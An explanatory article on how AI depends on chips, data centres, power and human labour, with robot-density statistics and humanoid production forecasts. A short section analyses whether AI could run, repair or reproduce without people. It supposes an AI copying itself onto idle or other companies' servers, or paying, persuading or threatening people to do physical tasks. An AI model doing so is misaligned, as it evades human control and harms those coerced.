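# Industrial automation forecasts and AI's dependence on physical infrastructure

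## What an AI system needs from the physical world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, and it needs a machine to run it. Large systems run in *data centres*, buildings that house many computers along with their power supply, cooling and network links. Data centres depend on chip factories, which in turn depend on mines, chemical works and power stations. Computing capacity, or the hardware that supplies it, is usually called *compute*. The *AI stack* is everything needed to produce and run AI systems: the mines and materials, the chip factories and their equipment, the data centres, the power supply, and the people and machines that work in them.

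Machines already do much of the work in the stack. Some researchers argue that they could eventually do all of it, while others think certain human jobs will be very hard to automate. Judging between these views requires knowing what the jobs are, and the easiest way to find out is to follow a single chip.

### From the quartz mine to the power plant

The chip is an AI accelerator, a processor designed for the vast number of multiplications an AI model performs. The American company Nvidia designs accelerators and outsources most of the manufacturing. It released a generation called Blackwell in early 2025 and has described stage by stage how those chips are made.

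Quartz enters the process in two places, first as the source of the chip's own silicon. This quartz comes from common rock. Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, calls the world's resources abundant and puts China's share of 2025 output at almost 80%. Producers strip the oxygen out of quartz to get silicon that is at least 98% pure, which is still far too impure for chips. Hemlock Semiconductor's *How Poly is Made* (2022) describes how the company purifies it further. Hemlock turns the silicon into a gas, trichlorosilane, and pumps it into a reactor fitted with thin silicon rods. When the operators switch on the electricity, silicon from the gas sticks to the rods and thickens them. The product, polysilicon, has about one foreign atom in a hundred billion. Workers then break the rods into chunks for shipping. Hemlock employs more than 1,000 people, but some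 work in polysilicon plants is automated. WACKER, a German competitor, reports in *From Silicon to Value* that it cleans its chunks with acid on a fully automated line. It also describes the energy demand of the whole process as exceptionally high, so chips depend on power stations even before they are used.

Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in a crucible made from a much rarer quartz. The melt is hotter than 1,400 °C, and a crucible of ordinary quartz would leach impurities into it. The best-known source of the rarer quartz is the district around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) describes how miners there dig up the quartz along with feldspar and mica, and how processors crush, wash and sort it before treating it with chemicals and heat.

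Sources disagree about how much chip production depends on that one town. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, attributes about 95% of the world's ultra-high-purity quartz to two companies there. The American Ceramic Society says the mine provides 70–90% of the supply for crucibles and claims that advanced chip production would halt within months without it. Goodin is more cautious, listing six other producing countries and noting that factory-grown quartz could replace mined quartz at a higher price. A stoppage would disrupt chip production, but these figures do not show that it would halt it.

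The next step is to make the wafer, a disc of silicon about a millimetre thick. In the method described by Siltronic, a wafer maker, workers melt polysilicon in the crucible and add a trace of another element to set its electrical behaviour. They dip in a seed crystal the width of a pencil, then slowly pull it upwards while turning it, and a single heavy crystal forms beneath it. A web of thin wire, which may be miles long, cuts the crystal into hundreds of wafers in one pass. Other machines then round the edges, etch away the damage and polish the faces. Growing the crystal is hard to teach from a manual. According to the American Ceramic Society, crystal growers learn as apprentices to master growers and take a long time to become skilled. Such know-how, which workers gain from practice and nobody has written down, is called *tacit knowledge*.

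The wafer then goes to a *fab*, a plant that makes semiconductor chips. Engineers have already finished the design by this point. Blank (2022) estimates in *The Semiconductor Ecosystem* that designing a complex processor takes a large team two to three years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for much of the industry, owns the fab for Blackwell. The fab's machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive polymer, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, develop the pattern like a photograph, and etch or treat the areas left bare. They repeat this cycle for each layer, and an advanced wafer may go through it 80 times or more, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. A Blackwell accelerator joins two of the resulting chips and has about 200 billion transistors in total.

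*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, touches on what work is left for people in a fab. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine tasks. People are there to repair the machines, day and night, and because somebody has to know which settings each tool needs to avoid particular faults. He adds that he does not know the industry well, so this is an informed guess.

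After the fab, the chips go to packaging, which connects them to memory and adds their external connections. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), the transcript of a keynote by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes how machines at TSMC and two other firms fix 32 chips and 128 stacks of memory onto a larger wafer that carries the wiring between them. This makes 16 accelerators, each with two chips and eight memory stacks. A testing company bakes the accelerators at 125 °C for several hours to weed out the weak ones. The packaging and test machines need people to set them up, load them and clear their faults.

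The division of labour between robots and people is easier to see at the server plant. Robots at Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, work around the clock, placing more than 10,000 components on each circuit board. Skilled technicians then assemble the finished boards, cooling blocks and cables into a rack. Each rack weighs 1.8 tonnes and has 72 accelerators and about 1.2 million components. Some of the assembly work is shifting to robots. NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that Foxconn was using wheeled humanoid robots in its factories for jobs such as placing parts and driving screws, but it did not say how many there were or how much of the work they did.

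One such rack draws 128 kilovolt-amperes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Computex 2025 Keynote Address Liveblog* (2025), roughly what a hundred American homes draw on average. A one-gigawatt data centre could power perhaps 7,800 racks, or about 560,000 accelerators, though cooling would reduce that number. Construction crews put up the building, electricians and pipefitters connect it, and technicians replace the parts that fail. Huang said in March 2026, in a transcript from NVIDIA (2026), that a gigawatt site costs about $40 billion before any computers are installed. A high figure serves his interests because it makes expensive chips look like a small addition, but nobody doubts that the buildings are costly. He also said that everyone in the business is looking for "land, power and shell".

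Finally, an AI system depends on power plants and the grid. Operators watch the controls, and crews service the turbines, replace transformers and repair the lines after storms.

BRG's *When the Chips Are Down*, a consulting firm's analysis, describes a supply chain with many branches rather than a single line from mine to chip. It lists gases, photomasks, etching equipment and measuring instruments among the other necessary parts. Each has its own factories and suppliers. NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. That count leaves out the people who make the factories' tools. Lee's examples extend to workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable or handle the last 1% of a job at a mine in Chile.

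Clara Collier, who chairs the debate between Cotra and Lee, asks where the stack ends, since the chips and energy that serve AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. There is no generally agreed boundary. The choice affects any claim about automation, because someone who counts only fabs and data centres has far fewer human jobs to account for than someone who also counts trucks, roads and copper mines.

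### Why software copies in seconds and hardware does not

A trained AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied in seconds or minutes using almost no resources. To run, though, a model must occupy the memory of one or more accelerators and use their processing time, and a second running copy needs its own share. Once every accelerator is busy, another copy can only wait or slow the others down.

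In an early 2026 essay, Cotra points out that AI systems could at first multiply on their existing hardware, by making their code more efficient or by distilling themselves into smaller models (training a small model to imitate a large one). She thinks these gains would eventually run out, and that further growth would then need more chips, buildings and power.

Chips are slow to make because each layer has to be built on top of the one before it. EMSNow, an electronics trade publication, reports that a wafer can need up to 1,400 process steps and that processing takes about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If 1,400 steps take 20 weeks, that is ten steps a day. Final assembly and test can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components.

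These are waiting times for one wafer. A fab has many wafers in progress at once, so a plant that takes four months to make each one can still ship chips every week. But if demand doubles, it cannot ship many more the next week. That would require more machines or another fab, and then the delays run to years. TSMC's plant in Arizona produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. In NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, the head of the Arizona operation spoke with pride of having got there from nothing in "a few short years", which is quick by the industry's standards.

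Better design and AI can shorten some delays. Huang says a Vera Rubin system takes two hours to install, compared with two days for its predecessor, because the designers removed the cables. NVIDIA reports that Foxconn expects one of its AI tools to cut the time it takes to trace the cause of a fault by 80%, though this is a customer's estimate in a supplier's publicity. The tool would speed up diagnosis, but wafers would still have to be processed one layer at a time.

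### Running, repairing and reproducing

Discussions of whether AI "needs" people often run together three capacities.

- *Running* is operating on hardware that already exists and works.
- *Repairing* is keeping that hardware, and its power and cooling, in working order when parts fail.
- *Reproducing* is making more of the hardware, from raw materials if need be.

An AI system can run, and copy itself in the ordinary software sense, without being able to repair its hardware. Suppose the staff of a data centre leave with everything switched on. The model running there can keep answering questions and writing code, and if it has access to an idle rack, it can start a second copy there. It may even control some *actuators*, devices that turn a control signal into physical movement, such as the motors that drive the cooling pumps. But if a coolant hose splits, the model can't mend it by changing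 the pump settings, and the rack that the hose cools shuts down.

If the system also had a robot that could fit a new hose and replace a dead server with one from the storeroom, it could repair itself until the storeroom was empty. To make an accelerator, it would still need the crystal growers, the fab and the 350 factories, or machines that could do their work.

The line between repair and reproduction blurs over time. The spare parts in the storeroom have to be manufactured, so a system that must last for decades needs manufacturing just to stay the same size. Cotra accordingly counts the eventual replacement of worn-out infrastructure as part of what a system needs to avoid powering down. How long the storeroom would last depends on how often parts fail, and fans and transformers have very different failure rates.

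The word "replication" can mislead, because an AI system that copies its files to another company's servers adds no hardware to the world. It takes over machines that people have made and still maintain. Intelligence alone doesn't give an AI system the physical capacities it lacks, either. Cotra gives the example of an AI system clever enough to run a power grid through robots, in a world where people never handed that work over. If the people vanished, the system might struggle to build the robots in time.

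The subject divides into three questions. The first is how automated industry will become. This covers mines, factories and warehouses in general, most of which have nothing to do with AI, and answering it partly involves counting robots. The second is whether machines could sustain the AI stack without people. A high degree of automation does not settle this, because a plant in which machines do 99% of the work may still stop if nobody does the remaining 1%. The third is what dependence on hardware prevents AI systems from doing in the meantime. It may prevent less than it seems to, since a system that cannot do a physical task such as fitting a hose might still be able to pay, persuade or threaten a person to do it.

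## How automated industry is today, and how that is measured

People who study industrial automation mostly use four measures. The *operational stock* is the number of robots in use at a given time. *Robot density* is that number divided by the number of workers. Some analysts estimate the share of tasks that machines do, and some companies report how many hours a plant can run with nobody in it. A factory can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a car plant might have hundreds of robots but never run for an hour without staff.

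### Counting robots

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives the latest count. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than in 2024 and over twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed more than 600,000 during the year, up 11%. The IFR is the robot industry's own association and collects data from nearly every robot maker in the world.

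China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. China has a smaller share of the robots already in use, because many of them date from years when it bought fewer. Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) puts the 2024 stock at 4,664,000 worldwide and over two million in China, or about 43% of the total.

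Three industries accounted for 72% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electronics makers installed 96,400, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700.

The figure of 5 million is an estimate. For every country except Japan, whose national association reports its own figure, the IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years and assumes that each robot leaves service after exactly 12 years (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). The stock grew by only about 420,000 in 2025, although factories installed over 600,000 robots, because the method removed those that had reached the age limit. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that robots last closer to 15 years, which would make the true stock larger, but Müller expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five, which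 would make it smaller.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an industrial robot. The IFR counts reprogrammable manipulators that move in at least three axes and can be adapted to different jobs. It leaves out most equipment built for a single purpose, such as automated warehouses, loaders for machine tools and the machines that put components on circuit boards. Foxconn's component-placing machines may therefore be missing from the 5 million, even though Nvidia calls them robots. The furnaces that grow silicon crystals and the saws that slice them are also missing, but robots that move wafers around a fab count if they have their own control system. A chemical works or a power station can be highly automated and have hardly any robots by the IFR's definition.

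### Robots per worker

A large country will have many robots even if its factories rely mainly on people. Robot density corrects for this by counting the industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) presents it as a measure of the degree of automation. The newest figures, for 2025, come from the IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The table puts them beside the IFR's 2024 figures, which came out only in April 2026. The 2023 figures are the original ones, from The Korea Herald's *S. Korea leads world in industrial robot adoption* (2024) and, for the world average, the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024).

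| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

South Korea has about one robot for every nine manufacturing employees, and the world has one for every 66. A robot may do a small part of one person's job or the work of several people, so RPP Noticias' *Corea del Sur lidera la automatización* misread the Korean figure for 2023 when it ran the headline that one in ten workers is a robot.

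China's robot density apparently fell by almost two thirds in 2024, even though its factories installed 295,000 robots that year, because the IFR changed its figure for the number of manufacturing workers. The old density of 470 assumed a workforce of about 37 million, as RPP Noticias reported. For 2024 the IFR used updated data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and two million robots at a density of 166 imply about 120 million workers. China ranked third in the world under the old workforce figure and 22nd under the new one. The world average also fell, although the world's stock of robots grew by 9%.

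South Korea's fall of about an eighth in robot density between 2024 and 2025 is also doubtful, since its factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025, only 1% fewer than the year before. A change in the employment data is a more likely cause than the mass scrapping of robots. Müller warns that these data are often preliminary and that the IFR has to revise them later.

Growth rates from a single release are probably safer than a comparison of two releases. *Roboterdichte*, the German version of the latest release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that robot density rose between 2020 and 2025 by about 24% in North America, 35% in the European Union, 47% in Asia and 147% in China. Comparisons between years also need to cover the same region. For 2024 the IFR gave a density of 267 for Western Europe and 231 for the European Union, so comparing the Western European figure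 with the Union's 240 for 2025 would wrongly suggest a decline.

Even with perfect data, robot density would only roughly indicate how much a country's factories depend on people. It rises when a firm buys robots, but also when a firm moves its most labour-intensive work abroad. The IFR notes that Singapore has a high density with a fairly small stock of robots because it has few manufacturing workers. The figures also cover only manufacturing, so they leave out the mines, building sites and power lines that AI depends on.

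A country could lead the world in robot density even if every one of its factories still needed staff. Robotics and Automation News (2024) reports that one factory in Taiwan has 108 robotic arms and 500 employees. That is equivalent to 2,160 robots per 10,000 employees, twice South Korea's average. The arms may also be idle much of the time. They ran for a total of 5,176 hours in October 2024, and if that total adds up the hours of every arm, the average arm worked for about 48 of the month's 744 hours.

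### The share of work that machines do

There are fewer estimates of how much work machines do than counts of robots. TechRadar's *The human infrastructure behind AI-ready manufacturing*, an opinion piece by a personnel executive, cites the consulting firm Deloitte as forecasting that people will still do more than 81% of manufacturing task hours even as AI adoption rises from 9% to 22% over the next couple of years. Because this is a second-hand forecast, it deserves little weight as a measurement, but it is consistent with the density figures, which show workers far outnumbering robots everywhere.

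The share also depends on which tasks are counted and how they are weighted. A survey of what factory workers do today will understate how much machines already do, because it misses work that no worker does. For example, the saws that slice silicon crystals do work that would take people a huge number of hours by hand, if they could do it at all. If analysts weight tasks by the hours they take, a ten-minute weekly repair hardly counts, even if the whole plant would stop without it.

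### Plants that run with the lights off

The number of hours a plant runs unattended is a better test of whether it needs people. Engineers call a plant that runs without staff on the floor a *lights-out* plant, because the machines can work in the dark. The best-known examples belong to FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls that uses its own products to make more of them.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes one of these plants. The plant's 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, cut metal parts for robots. A robot finds the part with a camera, adjusts its grip to the part's size, and loads it into the fixture that holds it for cutting. Because robot parts have complicated shapes, the robots can swap between hands with different fingertips, which automates some of the changeover from one part to the next. The engineers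 worry most about minor stoppages, because a trivial fault at night or over a weekend could leave the machines idle until somebody came in. If a camera fails to spot a part, the system tries again without halting.

FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives a second example, a sheet metal factory that opened in 2000 to make the cabinets for robot controllers. In one of its buildings, robots do all the cutting, bending, welding and painting.

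FANUC says its machining runs for "long hours, including nights and weekends." A journal article, *Direct input and output system*, describes a FANUC system for 720 hours (30 days) of unattended production. The article is an insider's account, since it draws on an interview with Tetsuro Mori, the engineer who created the system's equipment for moving materials. SEISANZAI Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports a shorter limit, 72 hours, for another Japanese plant, DS3. Its owner had to automate the removal of metal shavings and spent cutting oil as well as the cutting itself, because a machine tool stops when it fills up with shavings.

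Industrial Automation India claims that several FANUC production lines run by themselves for weeks, and that the factory barely needs lighting, heating or walkways for people. It adds that people still design, program and supervise the system and do preventive maintenance. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example*, FANUC's Shinichi Tanzawa says that the company has more than 4,000 robots in its own factories and that robots in one factory assemble new robots.

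FANUC itself is more modest, and its European website claims long unmanned hours only for machining, which is one stage of production. At the headquarters factories that make moulding and wire-cutting machines, FANUC shows workers assembling units alongside *collaborative robots*, which are designed to share a workspace with people. The workers and robots lift and fit heavy parts together while a computer system tracks progress and gives instructions for each task. "Robots build robots" is therefore true of some of the work at FANUC, but even though the company has good reason to show that it can do without people, they are still part of the process.

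An unattended run is also weak evidence of what would happen if nobody ever came back. The run ends when the plant has no more raw parts, a tool wears out, or the machines can't clear a fault.

### A plant that automates 95% of its labour

Suppose a plant has 100 workers and makes 1,000 gearboxes a day, or ten per worker. If the owner automates 95% of the labour hours and keeps production the same, five workers remain and output per worker rises twentyfold, to 200 gearboxes a day. In general, if machines take over a share *s* of the hours and total output stays the same, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The factor is 100 at 99% automation and 1,000 at 99.9%.

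If the five workers stay at home, nobody clears jams, replaces worn tools or brings in new castings, and the plant soon stops. Its output without workers is therefore zero. It would also be zero if the plant were 99% or 99.9% automated, and would remain zero until machines could do all the essential work. Output per worker rises as automation increases, but the owner can't tell from these figures how far the plant is from running without workers.

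Without workers, the plant's long-run output is zero. If it could run unattended for 720 hours (30 days), it would make 30,000 gearboxes before it stopped, which is more than enough to cover a two-week absence.

The example also assumes that the last 5% of the work is essential, and some of it might not be. If two of the five workers swept the floor and filled in timesheets, the plant could run almost as well without them. But a job that takes only one hour in a thousand may be the one that everything else depends on. Whether a plant needs people depends on which jobs are left and how long it can run if nobody does them, and the percentage of work automated measures neither.

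Owners also have limited reason to close the gap. Once a firm has automated 95 of 100 jobs, automating the other five saves only five more wages and may require a machine that can diagnose faults nobody has seen before. Many firms would stop at 95 and consider the project a success.

The trade press suggests that this remaining work is valuable and hard to staff. *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, a contributed article in Automation World, argues that the hardest job to fill is keeping an automated line running and improving it. The article describes a Georgia company that builds automated warehouses for large retailers. The retailers could not run the warehouses, so the company began leasing out its own mechanics, who remain on its payroll, and it is hiring 300 more technicians this year. A factory that leased mechanics this way would have fewer employees of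 its own, so its robot density and output per worker would both look better, but it would need just as many people to keep it running.

The problem gets worse along a supply chain. Suppose each of the 350 factories behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems had a 99% chance of being able to run indefinitely without staff, these chances were independent, and the chain needed every factory. The chance that the whole chain could run without staff would be 0.99^350, or about 3%. Real chances would not be independent, since a robot that could repair the machines in one factory could probably repair them in many others. Some factories could also replace one another. Both facts would raise the 3%, perhaps by a lot, but one essential factory that still needed mechanics would stop the chain.

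## Forecasts of robot numbers and of full automation

Forecasters predict robot numbers in three ways. Some extend a past trend. Some estimate how many robots the world's factories and parts suppliers could make if demand were almost unlimited. Others use their own judgement or the average of a crowd's. The choice of method probably matters little for industrial robots, which have sold steadily for decades, but it matters a great deal for *humanoid robots*, which have a roughly human form so that they can work in places built for people.

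### Industrial robots up to 2029

In September 2026 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecast that factories would install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026, 9% more than in 2025, and 806,000 in 2029. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) puts the average growth after 2026 at 7% a year. The IFR expects firms to buy more robots as they move production back to high-wage countries and as workforces age. It also expects AI and better sensors to let robots do more jobs, and easier programming to make them cheaper to install. For China, the largest market, the IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) forecasts likely growth of 5% to 10% a year until 2029.

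Growth at this pace would leave the world far from full automation. Factories would install about 2.9 million robots from 2026 to 2029. Even if they scrapped none of their old ones, they would have only about 8 million. If the manufacturing workforce stayed the same size, that would be roughly 240 robots per 10,000 employees, less than a quarter of the 2025 density in South Korea, where factories still employ many people.

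### Extending the humanoid trend

Humanoid production is growing much faster, but from almost nothing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025. They also used the trend since 2022 to calculate each type's *doubling time*, the time production takes to double. They did the study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

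| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months from 16,000 a year, it would reach about 65 million a year after six years (16,000 × 2¹²). After nine years it would reach about 4 billion a year, or one new humanoid annually for every two people alive. The trend therefore has to end at some point, and it could end early. After five doublings, or two and a half years, production would reach about 500,000 a year, which is as many humanoids as the world's current output of *precision reducers* could support. A reducer is a gearbox between a motor and a joint that trades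 speed for torque (turning force), so that a small, fast motor can lift a heavy limb.

Denain and Rivière's own extrapolation gives about 75 million humanoids for 2031. It probably differs from the 65 million figure because they count all the humanoids in the world by then, while 65 million is a single year's production. Their figure of 593 million wheeled robots makes sense only as a running total, since a doubling time of 42 months would bring yearly production to just over 100 million.

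Denain and Rivière don't believe the humanoid figure themselves, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers today also want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can do little useful work, so these sales are a poor guide to sales to factories. Still, Denain and Rivière give the trend some weight, because manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines or organise their supply chains and so have easy improvements left to make.

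They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers use those robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have cut prices by over 90% compared with the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. If humanoids become useful, they might follow a similar path, but the quadruped trend can't show whether they will.

### What a surge in demand could do

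Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Buyers would want almost unlimited numbers, and manufacturers would have all the money they could use. Denain and Rivière look for precedents in wars, when governments needed far more of some complicated product at short notice. The table shows the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after each demand shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

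| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

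Denain and Rivière settle on a speedup of 1.4 to 2.2 times, which fits four of the six cases but not rubber or drones. Quadruped production, for example, now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, and by 2.2 gives 5.1, so production would double roughly every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

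The forecast for humanoid robots assumes that a wartime-style surge in production begins at the end of 2027, after growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. Production would then be about 200,000 a year. Three years of the surge would raise it to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

This comparison with wartime production could err in either direction. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or artillery shells, so companies might invest more than any wartime industry did. But in the Second World War governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, and a robot company can't do that.

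Estimates based on factories and parts are lower. Tesla's Shanghai plant began making trial cars eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière think that with enough money, a Chinese robot factory would take six to nine months to build, compared with the usual 10 to 12. They also think a new one in most Western countries would take two years or more, though refitting an existing American car plant could cut that to six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants.

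The estimate of floor space depends on a production target from Agility, an American maker of humanoid robots. Its 70,000-square-foot factory makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and the target is 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that the real capacity is 60% of the target, still at least 12 times current output. In support, they point out that car plants produce a similar number of vehicles per square foot.

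Parts are the tighter limit. For each component, Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output by the number one robot needs. The results would hold only if robot makers bought the entire supply, so the real limits are lower.

| Component | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
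| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

The table omits cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring because the world already makes them in such large quantities that robots would barely affect demand. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras produced.

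The limit of 500,000 humanoids a year comes from two types of reducer. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six for joints that carry heavy loads, such as those in the thighs. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and each humanoid needs four, often in the elbows. Strain wave reducers, which fit into tight spaces such as wrists, are less scarce for now, but these figures are for a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave, current output would support only about 200,000 humanoids a year.

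Manufacturers could expand production of reducers much more easily than production of advanced chips. Reducer tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms are already expanding aggressively and accepting lower margins than the Japanese companies that have long led the business. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase in reducer output by 2030 a reasonable minimum even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

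Denain and Rivière estimate how fast the world could be making humanoids at the end of 2030, three years after the imagined surge. They call 1.5–3 million a year "clearly achievable" and consider 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand quickly and the new factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simple hands. These ranges are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime cases, mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8–15 million a year, and they consider 100–200 million drones a year achievable.

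All of these numbers are estimates of what industry could do if the robots were already good enough, so they aren't predictions for 2030. They are also based on an expansion run by ordinary managers and workers, and they exclude the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which could speed up the expansion later.

Timothy B. Lee is more pessimistic about the same stage. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra, he says it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Denain and Rivière's plausible range suggests a shorter time. If the world were making 5–10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and production then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million by about 2034, six or seven years after the surge. Lee's estimate may be longer partly because he requires the robots to be cheap and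 easy to repair, and allows time for regulators to approve them.

### What banks expect by 2060

Most of the long-range forecasts come from investment banks, whose analysts combine price trends with judgements about who will buy the robots. The banks' clients include companies and investors with money in robotics. Goldman Sachs (2024) warns investors in its forecast that it may have a conflict of interest that could affect its objectivity.

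The Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) gives the highest numbers. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) gives lower ones, as does a UBS forecast described in Zhang's *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says* (2025). Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) gives no world total, but it forecasts that Korean supply chains will support 412,000 humanoids in 2035 and that Korean companies will have a 30% share of world production. Together, these figures imply a world total of about 1.4 million. The lowest figure for 2035 is from the market research firm Interact Analysis, reported in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026).

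| Forecaster | Humanoids sold per year | Humanoids in use |
|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | over 700,000 in 2035 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | about 1.4 million in 2035 (implied) | – |
| Bank of America Institute | 1.2 million in 2030, 10 million in 2035 | 300 million in 2040, 3 billion in 2060 |
| UBS | 86 million in 2050 | 2 million in 2035, 300 million in 2050 |
| Morgan Stanley | – | about 1 billion in 2050 |

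The forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of about 14. A shortage of parts alone can't explain the low ones, because Goldman Sachs expects no more humanoids in 2035 than Denain and Rivière think industry could clearly make by the end of 2030, given enough demand. The low forecasters must therefore expect demand to limit sales. Interact Analysis attributes current sales to subsidies, small trials and strategic partnerships, and it doesn't expect the commercial turning point until 2032.

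The banks also disagree about who will buy the robots. Morgan Stanley expects about 90% of humanoids in 2050 to do simple, repetitive work in industry and commerce, and only 80 million to be in homes. It expects adoption to be slow until the mid-2030s because a robot that can do many kinds of housework needs about another decade of development. Bank of America expects 62% of humanoids to be in homes by 2060, which accounts for most of the difference between its forecast of three billion robots and Morgan Stanley's one billion.

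Bank of America's forecast also requires very fast growth between 2035 and 2040. Its yearly sales figures add up to about 29 million humanoids by the end of 2035. Reaching 300 million in use by 2040 would require selling roughly 270 million more in five years, even if none of the earlier ones wore out. Annual sales would have to grow by more than 60% a year from 10 million in 2035, without long delays from shortages of parts, factories or customers.

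All of these forecasts depend on cheap robots. Bank of America estimates that the parts in a Chinese-built humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Morgan Stanley estimates that a whole humanoid cost about $200,000 in rich countries in 2024 and expects that to fall to $50,000 by 2050, or as little as $15,000 in poorer countries that buy from Chinese suppliers.

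The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* shows how such estimates work. It starts with a humanoid that costs about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost to just under $11,000 ($100,000 × 0.8¹⁰). This result is extremely sensitive to the 20% rate. Rates in other industries range from 5% to 40%, which after ten doublings would give prices from about $60,000, more than most households could afford, to about $600, less than many phones cost.

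Bank of America says its forecast might fail because today's humanoids are too fragile to run around the clock in a factory, their batteries don't last long, and repairs are expensive. Fortune (2026) adds that no forecast can fully model the technical, regulatory and economic obstacles between now and 2060.

### Forecasts of full automation

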